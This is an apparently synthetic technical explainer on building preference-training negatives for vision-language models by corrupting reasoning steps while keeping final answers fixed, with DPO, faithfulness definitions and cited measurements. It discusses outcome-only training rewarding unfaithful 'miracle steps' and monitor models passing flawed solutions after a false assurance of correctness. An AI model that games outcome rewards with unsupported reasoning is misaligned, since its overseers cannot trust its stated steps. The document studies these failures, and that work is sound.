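# Keeping the final answer fixed while corrupting reasoning steps, to build negatives for visual reasoning training

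## Right answers, wrong steps and preference training

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and writes text. Many current VLMs write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer a question about a chart, photograph or diagram. Developers often check only the final answer during training, because comparing it with an answer key takes almost no effort, while checking the reasoning takes a person or another model. But a model can reach the right answer through false statements about the image, and checking only the answer doesn't catch them.

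One remedy is to take two traces that end in the same correct answer, one sound and one with a mistake, and train the model away from the faulty one. The faulty trace is a same-answer negative. One way to create it is to have a model insert a single error into a good response without changing the answer. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) used this method to make test items for judge models, which decide which of two responses is better.

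Suppose a photo shows three red cups and two blue cups on a wooden table, and the question is whether there are more red cups than blue ones. A sound trace is "There are three red cups and two blue cups, and three is more than two," and the answer is yes. Below, x stands for the image and question together, c for the trace and a for the answer.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same x, a chosen one and a rejected one. For the cups, the chosen response could be the sound trace and the rejected one a trace that starts from four red cups, with both ending in yes. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a collection of such pairs into a training loss:

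$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen response is y⁺ and the rejected one is y⁻. Each response y = (c, a) consists of a trace c and its answer a. D is the set of pairs, and 𝔼 is the average over D. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with parameters θ, gives to the whole response y. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy usually taken just before this stage of training. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The positive constant β sets how far the model has to move from the reference before the loss levels off; a smaller β allows a larger move.

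At the first step, the model and its frozen copy agree, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.14, and the loss drops to about 0.63. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor.

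The loss treats y⁺ as better and y⁻ as worse, each as a whole, without recording why. The only information about the reason is in the differences between the two texts. *Reasoning Matters* (2026), which applies preference training to the reasoning of VLMs, also treats each trace as a single unit and leaves preferences over individual steps to future work.

### Four combinations of steps and answers

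Steps can be sound or unsound and answers right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound steps** | Three red, two blue, three is more than two: yes | Three red, two blue, three is more than two: no |
| **Unsound steps** | Four red, two blue, four is more than two: yes | Two red, two blue, the numbers are equal: no |

An answer-based label is 1 when the final answer a matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. Because the label depends only on a, both traces in the "right answer" column get a 1, and collecting more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish them.

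There are many ways to do this on the cups question. If each colour could have zero to five cups, there are 36 possible pairs of counts, and 15 of them have more red than blue. Only one of the 15 matches the photo, but a model could write any of the other 14, compare the numbers correctly and get full marks. Asking for the total number of cups would rule out some of these wrong pairs, but four red and one blue would still give the correct total of five.

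Preference pairs built from answer labels have the same problem. If the chosen response is drawn from traces that end in yes and the rejected one from traces that end in no, the chosen response may be the four-cup trace and the rejected one the trace with the correct count but the wrong final answer. DPO would then push the model toward the false count.

*Perceptual-Evidence Anchored Reinforced Learning for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. It argues that the model learns plausible-looking steps based on a misreading of the image, because those steps are rewarded when the answer is correct. The paper's method adds a separate reward for answering simple factual questions about the image.

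There is a small before-and-after comparison in *Perception-R1* (2025). One of the Qwen VLMs in that study solved 30 of 50 problems before answer-only training, and 11 of those 30 traces contained a wrong description of something in the image. After the training it solved 38, and 15 of the 38 traces had such an error. Accuracy went up and the faulty share stayed about where it was, at 37% and then 39%. (With counts this low the two-point difference means nothing.)

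The study counted a wrong description only if the description was essential for reaching the correct answer. The model still answered correctly in these cases, either because the mistake was too small to change the result of the final comparison, as with the fourth red cup, or because the answer did not come from the description at all.

### Two senses of faithfulness

Those two explanations correspond to two properties that both go by the name of faithfulness.

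A trace has visual faithfulness when its steps are true of the image. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) applies the term only to perception steps, which describe what is in the image, such as "there are three red cups". It excludes reasoning steps such as "three is more than two", which an image can't confirm or refute. A trace has causal faithfulness when the final answer depends on its steps, so that changing the steps can change the answer. Uppaal and colleagues describe how a model's internal features may instead lead directly to an answer, through a spurious correlation or a learned language pattern. The trace then justifies the answer but plays no part in producing it.

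A trace can be visually faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, and vice versa. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that the answer to questions of the form "are there more of these than those?" is usually yes. It correctly counts three red objects and two blue ones, then answers yes. If we change its counts to one red and four blue and let it finish from there, it still answers yes, so its answer didn't depend on the counts even though the original ones were correct.

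A second model mistakes a shadow for a cup, writes that there are four red cups and two blue ones, and answers yes. If we change the four to a one, the model answers no, so its answer depends on its steps even though one of them is false.

The word "can" matters in the definition of causal faithfulness because some edits to the steps should not change the answer. If three red cups are changed to four, any model that reasons properly should still answer yes, so one edit without effect proves little. Testing causal faithfulness requires altering the steps and checking whether the answer changes, whereas someone competent can check visual faithfulness just by comparing the trace with the picture. Most of the available measurements are of visual faithfulness, and they provide little evidence about how the model arrived at its answer.

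### How often right answers come with false steps

Estimates of how often right answers come with false steps range from under 2% to over 40%. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the tasks and in what each study counts as a false step.

The oldest and most direct measurement comes from *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu, 2025), which gave VLMs 150 diagram puzzles of the sort found in IQ tests, 135 from LogicVista and 15 from MathVista. Kanade and Ganu then hand-annotated the responses of the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for perception, reasoning and arithmetic errors. The model got 41% of the puzzles right. Of those correct responses, 29.0% contained a perception error and 54.8% had no errors of any kind. The percentages are consistent with 62 correct responses, 18 of them with a perception error, so sampling error alone is around eleven points either way. The main text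 gives no figure for agreement between annotators, and the result covers one model on one narrow type of puzzle.

The best source on newer models is *World Models in Words* (Bourigault, 2026), which tested seven VLMs on physics questions about scenes such as a block on an incline or a collision. The core test set has 200 synthetic scenarios from 17 problem families. Each model had to fill in a fixed form with the initial state, the change and the physical rule behind it, the resulting state, and the answer. A program then checked the form, for instance by comparing stated quantities with the known ones and testing whether the acceleration pointed the same way as the net force.

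| Model | Answers correct | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 42% |

The share falls steadily as accuracy rises, but it is still nearly a fifth for the strongest model in the group. These figures measure more than visual faithfulness, because an invalid trace can describe the scene correctly and then predict an impossible motion or contradict its own answer.

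The reliability of these percentages depends on the checking program. Two people with a background in introductory physics labelled 400 traces without seeing its output, and they agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Against their settled labels, the program had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.78, so about one flag in six was wrong and it missed about a fifth of the real faults. The wrong flags raise the measured fault rate, while the missed faults lower it. Some of the program's rules are also crude. One looks for expected keywords in the stated physical law, so a correct but unusually worded trace could fail it. The paper's inventory of released materials also lists the 400-trace audit as a "target", although the text reports its results. The ranking of the models seems more reliable than any single percentage.

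*Seek-and-Solve* (2026) found that few right answers relied on invalid visual clues. Its questions concern everyday scenes, and its stricter scoring rejects a right answer if a clue behind it refers to an object that does not exist or is irrelevant to the question. Accuracy fell by 1.95% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 1.2% for Claude 3.7 and 0.44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These losses are measured over all questions, so they would be somewhat larger as a share of correct answers, but still far below 30%. The scoring also checks less of the reasoning, since a model that points to the right cups but miscounts them has still named objects that exist and are relevant. Still, the result suggests that rates from physics diagrams or IQ puzzles may not apply to ordinary photographs.

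Uppaal and colleagues measured the share of perception steps that are false across all traces, whether the answer was right or wrong. They tested four 7-billion-parameter models, all reasoning-trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On MMVP, a set of 300 perception questions, the rates were 6.9% for MM-Eureka, 8.2% for Ocean-R1, 8.4% for ThinkLite-VL and 11.8% for OpenVLThinker. ThinkLite-VL reached 13.4% on the perception part of MMEvalPro and 22.0% on HallusionBench. The share of traces with at least one false step would be higher than these per-step rates. The hand-annotated traces averaged a little over three perception steps, so at 8.4% per step, about a quarter of them would contain a false step if errors were independent. Errors probably cluster (one trace had eight), which would lower that share.

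The judge in that study was another VLM, Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote a description of the image before it labelled the steps. On 300 traces, its counts of perception steps matched the human counts closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.93. The correlation for false steps was 0.69, above the 0.6 the team treats as acceptable, but it was only 0.56 on the ScienceQA portion. The human annotators were the authors. The comparison used the number of false steps per trace, so the judge and a person could agree perfectly while marking different steps as false. This hardly matters for an overall rate, but it would matter a good deal if the judge were used to pick which step to correct.

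Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) built *VERIFY*, a benchmark of 600 visual puzzles, mainly from China's civil service examination, with human-written reasoning for each. They report that models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, but they don't say how often. A right answer on this benchmark would be weak evidence of correct reasoning, because the best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 21.5% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing.

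Their trial of judges is more informative. Three language models rated how well o1's traces on 40 puzzles matched the human solutions, and average scores ranged from 6.35 to 8.35 out of 10, although o1 had solved only 6 of the puzzles. A wrong answer can follow from mostly sound reasoning, so the high scores alone don't show that the judges were wrong. But when one judge, DeepSeek-R1 70B, compared both o1's traces and the human solutions with an expanded version of the human solutions, it gave the traces 8.35 and the human solutions 8.80. Because it barely distinguished the two, it would be of little use for finding false steps.

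In *ViFP*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to find false positives, their term for right answers reached by a wrong path, without an outside judge. They ask a model the question directly, then lead it through a series of sub-questions, and look at the cases where the direct answer was right but the answer after the sub-questions was wrong. If the same path yields both answers, they count the direct response as a false positive. On the photo questions of A-OKVQA, the final version of the method flagged 16 false positives for GPT-4o and 22 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

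Those counts don't measure how often right answers come with wrong steps. The method doesn't flag a model that finds four red cups both times and answers yes both times, and no one manually checked the flagged cases. The method detects something closer to a missing link between the reasoning and the answer than to a false statement about the image.

*GRACE* (2026), a text-only study, labels the steps in reasoning traces about a supplied text. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The paper illustrates two ways this happens. In one, the model ignores the supplied text and relies on remembered information that happens to be correct. In the other, it makes a mistake, partly detects it a step later and recovers.

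The second case complicates training against false steps. The trace "four red cups; no, one of those is a shadow, so three" contains a false statement but reaches its answer through sound reasoning. A checker that marks any trace with a false sentence as faulty will give it the same label as a trace that never corrects the miscount, and training on that label would discourage the correction along with the mistake.

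## Editing a trace so that the right answer survives

A builder who wants same-answer negatives can search a model's output for right answers with false steps, but then someone has to find the false steps. Editing avoids the search, because the builder starts from a good trace and has a mistake put into it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a question that several models answer correctly, such as whether the photo shows more red cups than blue ones.
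2. Take one of the correct responses: "There are three red cups and two blue cups, and three is more than two. Yes."
3. Instruct a language model, the editor, to insert one small error and leave the final answer alone. It might change three red cups to four and adjust the comparison to match.
4. Check that the edited trace still ends in yes and that the new statement is false.
5. Label the original as chosen and the edit as rejected.

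Both traces in the pair then have the same answer and almost the same wording. Not every method that inserts errors keeps the answer fixed. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes an engine that alters a condition read from the image and then has the model continue from the altered condition, so the answer can change.

### The M-JudgeBench pairs

The best-documented example of the editing procedure is M-JudgeBench, the benchmark for judge models in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*. Of its 3,712 pairs, 738 test whether a judge can spot an inserted error when both final answers are correct. The team took questions from seven existing benchmarks and sampled responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V. GPT-4.1 then extracted the final answers and compared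 them with the answer key. For the 738 process-error pairs, the team selected relatively easy questions that several models consistently got right.

Choosing easy questions makes it more likely that the original trace is sound, but doesn't guarantee it. It also limits the set to questions the models already answer well.

The editor received one of three prompts, depending on the type of error. The reported percentages imply 248 visual, 238 logical and 252 incidental pairs.

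- For **visual perception errors**, the editor had to change information about the image so that it no longer matched the picture, while keeping the reasoning plausible.
- For **logical fallacies**, it had to introduce a subtle flaw in the reasoning steps and stay close to the correct logic.
- For **incidental mistakes**, it had to make one or two slips, such as a misspelling, a change from 3.14 to 3.41 or a missing half-sentence, and preserve 95% of the text.

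All three prompts required the editor to keep the final answer unchanged. The visual and logical prompts also required a single small error that people would hardly notice. The editor returned the modified response with an explanation of what it had changed, so the builder has a record of where the error is.

The rule about making errors hard to notice works against the aim of producing a mistake in the reasoning, because the easiest way to follow it is to change something unimportant. A misspelling, which counts as the incidental type, also doesn't make any step false, so training a model against misspelled traces would teach it to spell rather than to reason.

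In two published examples, the editor followed such instructions only loosely. In one, a family tree shows unaffected parents with an affected daughter, and the correct answer is autosomal recessive inheritance. The original trace rules out X-linked recessive inheritance because an affected daughter would need a recessive allele from her father, who is unaffected. The editor changed the daughter to a son. A son needs only one such allele, from his mother, so X-linked recessive inheritance is possible again and the trace no longer supports its answer.

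The editor explained that autosomal recessive inheritance can occur in either sex. That is true, but it only shows that the answer is compatible with the error. The question asks for the most likely type of inheritance, and the trace reaches its answer by ruling out the others. The later lines also still call individual 4 female, so a judge could find the contradiction without looking at the image.

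The benchmark classes the other example as a logical fallacy. The task is to name an organelle, and the answer is mitochondrion. The editor mostly changed descriptions, writing that the outer membrane appears slightly folded inward, that the inner folds seem parallel and unbranched, and that chloroplasts have three membranes. The prompt allowed one change, but the editor made at least three, and none is clearly an invalid inference. The chloroplast claim may not be false, since the editor explained that it was counting a double membrane plus the internal thylakoid membranes.

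The paper reports no human check of the inserted errors. It says the team used an automatic filter that kept only pairs in which the chosen answer matches the key and the rejected answer differs from it. Read literally, this rule would delete all 738 process-error pairs. Both published examples have the correct answer on the rejected side, so the team can't have applied the rule to them. Most likely it covered only the other 2,974 pairs, which contrast a right answer with a wrong one, and the paper omits the exception. Same-answer pairs need a filter that keeps a pair only if both answers match the key. The paper doesn't describe one, so it is unclear how often the editor changed the answer by mistake.

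### How well judges spot the edits

The judges chose the better of two responses, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on short traces with different answers and on the three types of same-answer pairs.

| Judge | Answers differ, same source model | Answers differ, different source models | Visual error | Logical error | Incidental error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
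| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6% | 87.2% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 56.8% | 67.7% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.1% | 60.9% | 93.6% | 97.1% | 83.7% |
| GLM-4.5V (thinking) | 61.4% | 77.8% | 97.6% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7% | 80.8% | 90.3% | 95.4% | 76.6% |
| R1-Reward | 51.2% | 55.6% | 79.8% | 79.0% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0% | 52.5% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 41.3% |

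Most judges did far better when the answers agreed. It would be a mistake to conclude that false steps are easier to find than wrong answers, because the two kinds of pairs come from different questions. The pairs with different answers come from questions that at least one strong model got wrong, and the judge has to work out which answer is right. The edited pairs come from easy questions, and the two texts are nearly identical. The judge only has to find the place where they differ and decide which version is better. (The judging prompt puts the correctness of the final answer first, but that cannot separate two responses with the same answer.)

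Finding a false step in a single trace is much harder. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions to text-only physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 24 had a right answer and a reasoning error that the model had made by itself. Eight monitor models read the solutions without an answer key and on average flagged only about half of the 24. One monitor raised that average by flagging almost every solution, sound or not. The questions were also much harder than those in M-JudgeBench, so the missing comparison text isn't the only reason for the difference.

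The 738 pairs are test items for judges, and the team didn't train on them. Its training pairs come from a tree search, in which a model explores many continuations of a solution step by step. The search produces both short and long responses, and the team paired correct ones with faulty ones.

Adding 13,000 of these pairs to about 142,000 existing preference pairs improved the judges' overall scores. However, accuracy on the incidental same-answer pairs fell for all six base models, for example from 92.1% to 84.5% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Accuracy on visual errors rose for three models and fell for the other three. The experiment therefore shows only that an editor can produce same-answer traces in quantity and that strong judges usually prefer the originals. It provides no evidence about what a VLM would learn from the edited traces.

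### Three ways an answer can survive an error

Suppose the original trace for the cups also mentions the wooden table. Let s be the facts it states (three red cups, two blue cups, wooden table) and f the rule that turns those facts into an answer, in this case "yes if red exceeds blue, otherwise no". A sound trace ends in a = f(s). The editor replaces s with a false description s′ and keeps a. There are then three possibilities:

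| Edited statement | Kind of error | What f(s′) gives | What the trace answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The table is made of glass" | Irrelevant | Yes | Yes |
| "There are four red cups" | Absorbed | Yes | Yes |
| "There is one red cup" | Broken link | No | Yes |

In an irrelevant error, f doesn't use the false fact, so no change to it could affect the answer. In an absorbed error, f uses the fact, but this change is too small to alter the result. In a broken link, f(s′) differs from a, but the trace still gives a.

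An editor can also keep the facts and corrupt the rule applied to them. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by crossing out both sixes, which is invalid but yields the correct 1/4. This would count as an absorbed error because the right answer follows from the wrong rule.

This division is a tool for analysis, not an established taxonomy. The closest published equivalent is Yeadon and colleagues' coding of 24 solutions with right answers and false steps. Seven errors count as irrelevant because they were in supplementary claims that the requested result didn't need. Another seven count as absorbed because they were numerical or algebraic errors that left the result unchanged. In one of these, the model introduced the same wrong factor twice and the two cancelled out. Eight errors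 were in exploratory work or were repaired before the conclusion. These fit none of the three kinds, because the final argument doesn't contain the false step.

In the remaining two solutions, the argument for the answer really failed. One question, about a mute on a violin bridge, asked among other things whether a resonance frequency moves up or down. The model argued that an amplitude decreases and answered "down", which is also correct for the frequency. The other question asked how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly claimed that two of them were identical. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still right. In both cases the faulty argument led to the answer given, so neither is a broken link, and by these descriptions none of the 24 is.

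Models do produce something close to broken links in other settings. Mang and colleagues classified 131 faults in solutions that reached the right answer, all from a small mathematics model trained only on outcomes. They called 21 of the faults "miracle steps", in which the correct expression suddenly appears after disconnected or invalid steps. When the model had to answer directly, without any reasoning, its 64 most probable answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other faults. This suggests that the model could often reach the answer without the derivation and wrote it down when the derivation failed. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the correct answer was often available for the other faults too.

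Editing probably produces more broken links than models produce on their own, because the editor has to reach a fixed answer no matter what it changes. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which a model imitating students' errors had to write reasoning that ended in a particular wrong answer. In one case it correctly derived 18, then arbitrarily revised the calculation to get 36. In another, it correctly reached 10, then subtracted without justification to get 4. An editor that has just written "one red cup" and must end in "yes" is in a similar position.

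### Coarse questions and absorbed errors

How often an edit leaves the answer unchanged depends largely on the question. In the cup example, if there can be zero to five cups of each colour, there are ten ways to change one of the two counts, five for each colour. The answer to "are there more red cups than blue ones?" remains yes for four of these edits, which change the red count to four or five, or the blue count to zero or one. If the editor changes a count by only one, as a rule of minimal change encourages, the answer remains yes for two of the four possible edits.

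Now suppose the question is "how many more red cups than blue ones are there?" and the answer is one. All ten edits change that answer. To keep it, the editor has to change both counts together, such as to four red and three blue, change something irrelevant, or break the link between the counts and the answer. A builder who wants single errors that leave the answer unchanged therefore needs questions for which many different descriptions give the same answer.

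In yes/no and multiple-choice questions, a reasoning error can leave the final answer unchanged. If the options for a bar's height are 20, 50 and 80, a reading of 47 leads to the same choice as a reading of 50. Mang and colleagues make the related point that imprecise reasoning can reach the right answer by chance when there are few possible answers. Their test problems have large answer spaces, with integers from 0 to 999 in one set and algebraic expressions in another. Even there, an error can leave the answer unchanged if the last operation discards information. In one of their examples, a solution gets x = −5 where x should be 5, but the question asks only for |x|.

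Coarse questions make it easy to construct reasoning errors that leave the answer unchanged, and they also make such errors common in a model's own output. Negatives built this way should therefore resemble at least some of the mistakes they are meant to prevent.

### What each kind is good for

An absorbed error gives the cleanest negative for teaching visual faithfulness on facts that matter to the question. In the cups example, both traces compare their counts correctly and answer yes, so the rejected trace's only error is its red count. Such a pair does little to strengthen the link between steps and answer, because the answer follows from the steps in both traces.

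An irrelevant error also targets visual faithfulness, but on a detail the question doesn't need. The pair with the glass table may discourage a model from inventing materials. It may also teach the model not to mention tables at all, which would satisfy the preference without improving perception. A builder who wants accurate descriptions in general might still include some of these pairs, but they are mostly a distraction if the aim is better reasoning.

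A broken link is the only one of the three in which the answer doesn't follow from the steps, so it is the natural choice for teaching a model not to ignore its own reasoning. But it usually contains two faults. "There is one red cup and there are two blue ones, so yes" has a false count and an invalid conclusion, and the preference label doesn't distinguish them. A model could learn to reject the text because one isn't more than two, which is easier than checking the count against the photo. If the negative is meant to teach the model to count correctly, it may not do so.

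The three kinds should therefore be kept distinct. A set made with a single instruction to insert an error and keep the answer will contain an unknown mixture of them, and it would be hard to attribute a change in the trained model's behaviour to any one kind.

### Checks on an edited pair

Comparing the final answers with the key is the easy part. The builder extracts both and discards the pair if either is wrong.

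The chosen trace's steps need checking too. If an image shows three cups, but the original trace counts four and the editor "corrupts" the count to three, the labels are backwards. *PRO-Step* (2026) measured how often flawed traces are chosen in text-only question answering with retrieved documents. When the team selected traces by outcome alone, 19.8% of the chosen traces in its DPO pairs were flawed but had the right answer. Selecting them with a model that scores individual steps reduced the share to 10.7%. Another language model labelled the flaws, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy.

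The builder needs something other than the editor to confirm that the edited step is false. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (Ong, Pala et al., 2025) used puzzles that come with a correct description of the image. GPT-4.1 made one subtle change to each description, which produced a test set of 1,000 true and 1,000 false perception steps. Because the original description is correct, a changed detail is very likely to be false. The test set contains separate steps rather than whole traces, so there was no final answer to preserve, but the same method would work for the cup counts in a full trace.

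Without such descriptions, people have to check the edits, and many edits fail. In *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 insert a single error into visual reasoning traces and started with 10,000 samples. Twenty experts inspected them over 23 days and rejected a sample if the error was incoherent or irrelevant to the question, if its assigned type was wrong, or if it could plausibly belong to more than one type. The first round left 3,929 samples, and 3,148 passed all three. Scoring for quality then reduced these to 1,997, or one in five of the original samples. None of the grounds for rejection concerned the final answer, and some would matter less for training than for a benchmark of error types. Someone building same-answer negatives might therefore reject fewer samples on those grounds, but would also have to check that the final answer had stayed the same.

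Checking every trace by hand is practical for small sets. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) did so for 42 text-only traces, each with one inserted error.

If a model does the checking, it probably shouldn't be told that the answer is right. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven monitors solutions with wrong answers and told them the answers were certified correct. Without an answer key, the monitors had located the first error exactly in 177 cases. In 98 of those cases, the monitor passed the solution as sound after the false assurance, compared with 2 when it saw the true answer. For a same-answer negative, the assurance would be true, but it could have the same effect. In the 24 naturally occurring cases of that kind, there was no evidence that giving the monitors the correct answer improved detection.

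A builder can test separately whether the step matters by cutting the trace right after the edit and letting a model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses this kind of intervention to test whether written steps constrain a text model's answer. In the cups example, the model should answer no after "one red cup", which identifies a broken link, and yes after either "four red cups" or "a glass table". To tell those last two edits apart, the builder has to try other values in the same place, because some other number of red cups will change the answer but no other table material will.

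Because models don't always continue in the same way, one continuation isn't enough. *Thought Anchors* (2025) resamples sentences in a trace and compares the resulting distributions of final answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_a p'(a)\,\log\frac{p'(a)}{p(a)}$$

Here p is the distribution of answers with the original sentence and p′ the distribution with the replacement. Suppose a model answers yes in 98% of continuations after either "three red cups" or "four red cups". The divergence is zero, although the second statement is false. If the share of yes answers falls to 10% after "one red cup", the divergence is about 3.2.

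The same limitation affects a common automatic method of labelling steps, which scores each step by the share of continuations from it that end in the correct answer. Ong and colleagues computed this score from 16 continuations per step and also had a stronger model judge each step directly. If all 16 continuations from "four red cups" end in yes, the false count gets a perfect score. These scores can show that an edit breaks the link to the answer, but they can't confirm that a step is wrong when the continuations absorb the error.

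A VLM that can still see the photo may also recount the cups after the cut and answer yes despite the edit, which would make a broken link look like an absorbed error. Withholding the image during the test mostly prevents this, because the model then has to rely on the facts in the text. The result shows what follows from those facts, which is enough to classify the edit, but it doesn't show whether the model would have used them if it could see the photo.

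A checker should judge separately whether a step is true and whether the answer follows from it, because either can fail alone. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an example of each from chart questions. A Qwen model misread the chart and gave a wrong answer that was consistent with its misreading, while a Molmo model extracted all three values correctly but calculated the wrong result. A checker that returns only "sound" or "unsound" would give both traces the same label, as it would for the examples with four red cups and one.

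## Logic problems: working out when the answer must change

In the cups example, anyone can see whether a new count changes the answer, because the rule only compares two numbers. Longer arguments are easier to misjudge, so an editor relying on intuition will sometimes keep an answer that the altered steps no longer support, or change one that they still support. Logic problems allow an exact check because they state all their premises, and a program called a solver can work out what follows from them.

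### When the answer has to change

Let P be the premises of a problem and q the statement it asks about, such as "Max is an animal". P ⊢ q means that a solver can derive q from P, P ⊬ q means that it can't, and ¬q is the negation of q. The premises then support the answer

$$A(P)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } P\vdash q \text{ and } P\nvdash\neg q\\ \text{no} & \text{if } P\vdash\neg q \text{ and } P\nvdash q\\ \text{unknown} & \text{if } P\nvdash q \text{ and } P\nvdash\neg q\end{cases}$$

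If a solver can derive both q and ¬q, the premises contradict each other and support no answer.

Suppose an editor alters a premise in a trace, so that the trace works from P′ instead of P. The trace's final answer must then change exactly when A(P′) differs from A(P). The correct answer to the question is still A(P), because the editor changed only the trace. In the cups example, P corresponds to the true facts s about the image, and P′ to the false description s′.

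An editor can also leave the premises alone and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. "Max is an animal and furry things are animals, so Max is furry" is invalid, because nothing says that all animals are furry. A solver run on the premises alone would miss this error, so the builder has to check each line against the lines cited to support it. If the faulty conclusion is true anyway, or no later step uses it, the answer doesn't have to change. Otherwise, whether it must change depends on how later steps use the conclusion.

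### Is Max an animal?

Take a problem with five premises:

- Max is a cat.
- Cats are mammals.
- Mammals are animals.
- Cats are furry.
- Furry things are animals.

The question is whether Max is an animal. The answer "yes" can be derived in two ways, one through "mammal" and one through "furry". The table shows a solver's results after various edits.

| Edit to the premises | Can it derive "Max is an animal"? | Can it derive "Max is not an animal"? | Supported answer |
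|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Cats are mammals" becomes "no cat is a mammal" | Yes, through "furry" | No | Yes |
| The same, and delete "furry things are animals" | No | No | Unknown |
| "No cat is a mammal" and "no furry thing is an animal" | No | Yes | No |
| Only "no furry thing is an animal" | Yes, through "mammal" | Yes, through "furry" | None |

The second row is an absorbed error if the trace reaches its answer through "furry". If the original trace only mentioned mammals, a one-word edit produces "Max is a cat, no cat is a mammal, and mammals are animals, so yes". The answer still follows from the full list of premises, but not from the steps in the trace, so this is a broken link. To turn it into an absorbed error, the editor has to rewrite the later steps to go through "furry".

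In the third row, "no" does not follow from "mammals are animals" and "Max is not a mammal", because Max could be some other kind of animal. Changing the answer to no would add a second error to the trace. If the question allows only yes or no, the builder needs a stronger edit, such as the one in the fourth row.

### Edit, recompute, then keep or change

The rule can be written as a procedure:

1. Alter one premise or one inference in a sound trace, and record which.
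2. Collect the statements that the later steps may now use. Run the solver on them twice, once to derive q and once to derive ¬q.
3. If the supported answer is the same as before, keep it and rewrite the later steps along a route that still works. This gives a same-answer negative.
4. If the supported answer is different, change it and rewrite the later steps to match. This gives a wrong-answer negative in which everything after the edit follows from it.
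5. If the solver derives both q and ¬q, discard the trace.

When the altered step is an inference, its faulty conclusion can contradict the premises, as when a trace concludes that Max is not a mammal from the true premise that cats are mammals. In step 2, the builder should therefore give the solver the faulty conclusion and only the premises that later steps still use. Someone who wants a broken link can keep the old answer in step 4, but should record that choice.

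Deleting premises can change the answer from "yes" or "no" to "unknown". If the premises are consistent, it can't change "yes" to "no", because removing premises never proves anything new. For the same reason, it can't change an answer that is already "unknown", so much of the reasoning in those problems can be corrupted in this way without changing the correct answer.

### Rewriting puzzle traces from the error onward

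In *PRISM-Bench*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2025) corrupted reasoning traces for visual puzzles, such as choosing the next figure in a sequence. They selected 1,044 puzzles from an exercise book of over 16,000 and had OpenAI's o3 model turn the book's solutions into numbered steps. For each puzzle, they drew a step k and one of 24 types of error, including wrong counts, reversed patterns and confusion of necessary with sufficient conditions. The model left the steps before k unchanged, put the error into step k, and regenerated all later steps to keep the trace coherent. Annotators then checked that the first error was clear and in the right place.

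This resembles steps 1 and 4 of the procedure, but without a solver. The instructions listed in the paper don't mention the final answer, so the model chooses it while trying to keep the story coherent. The paper prints nine corrupted traces in full, and seven end with a different answer from the original.

Some of the corrupted steps required the answer to change. In one puzzle, the figures in the second row each have three crossing points, as does option C. The corrupted trace gives the count as four, which only option D matches, so the answer becomes D. In another puzzle, the number of symmetry axes runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, so the next figure should have two, which is option D. The corrupted trace replaces this pattern with a rule that any number above one will do. Option D still satisfies that rule, but so does option A, which has four axes, so the rule permitted the change to A without requiring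 it. In a third case, the model changed only the last step, which names option C instead of A.

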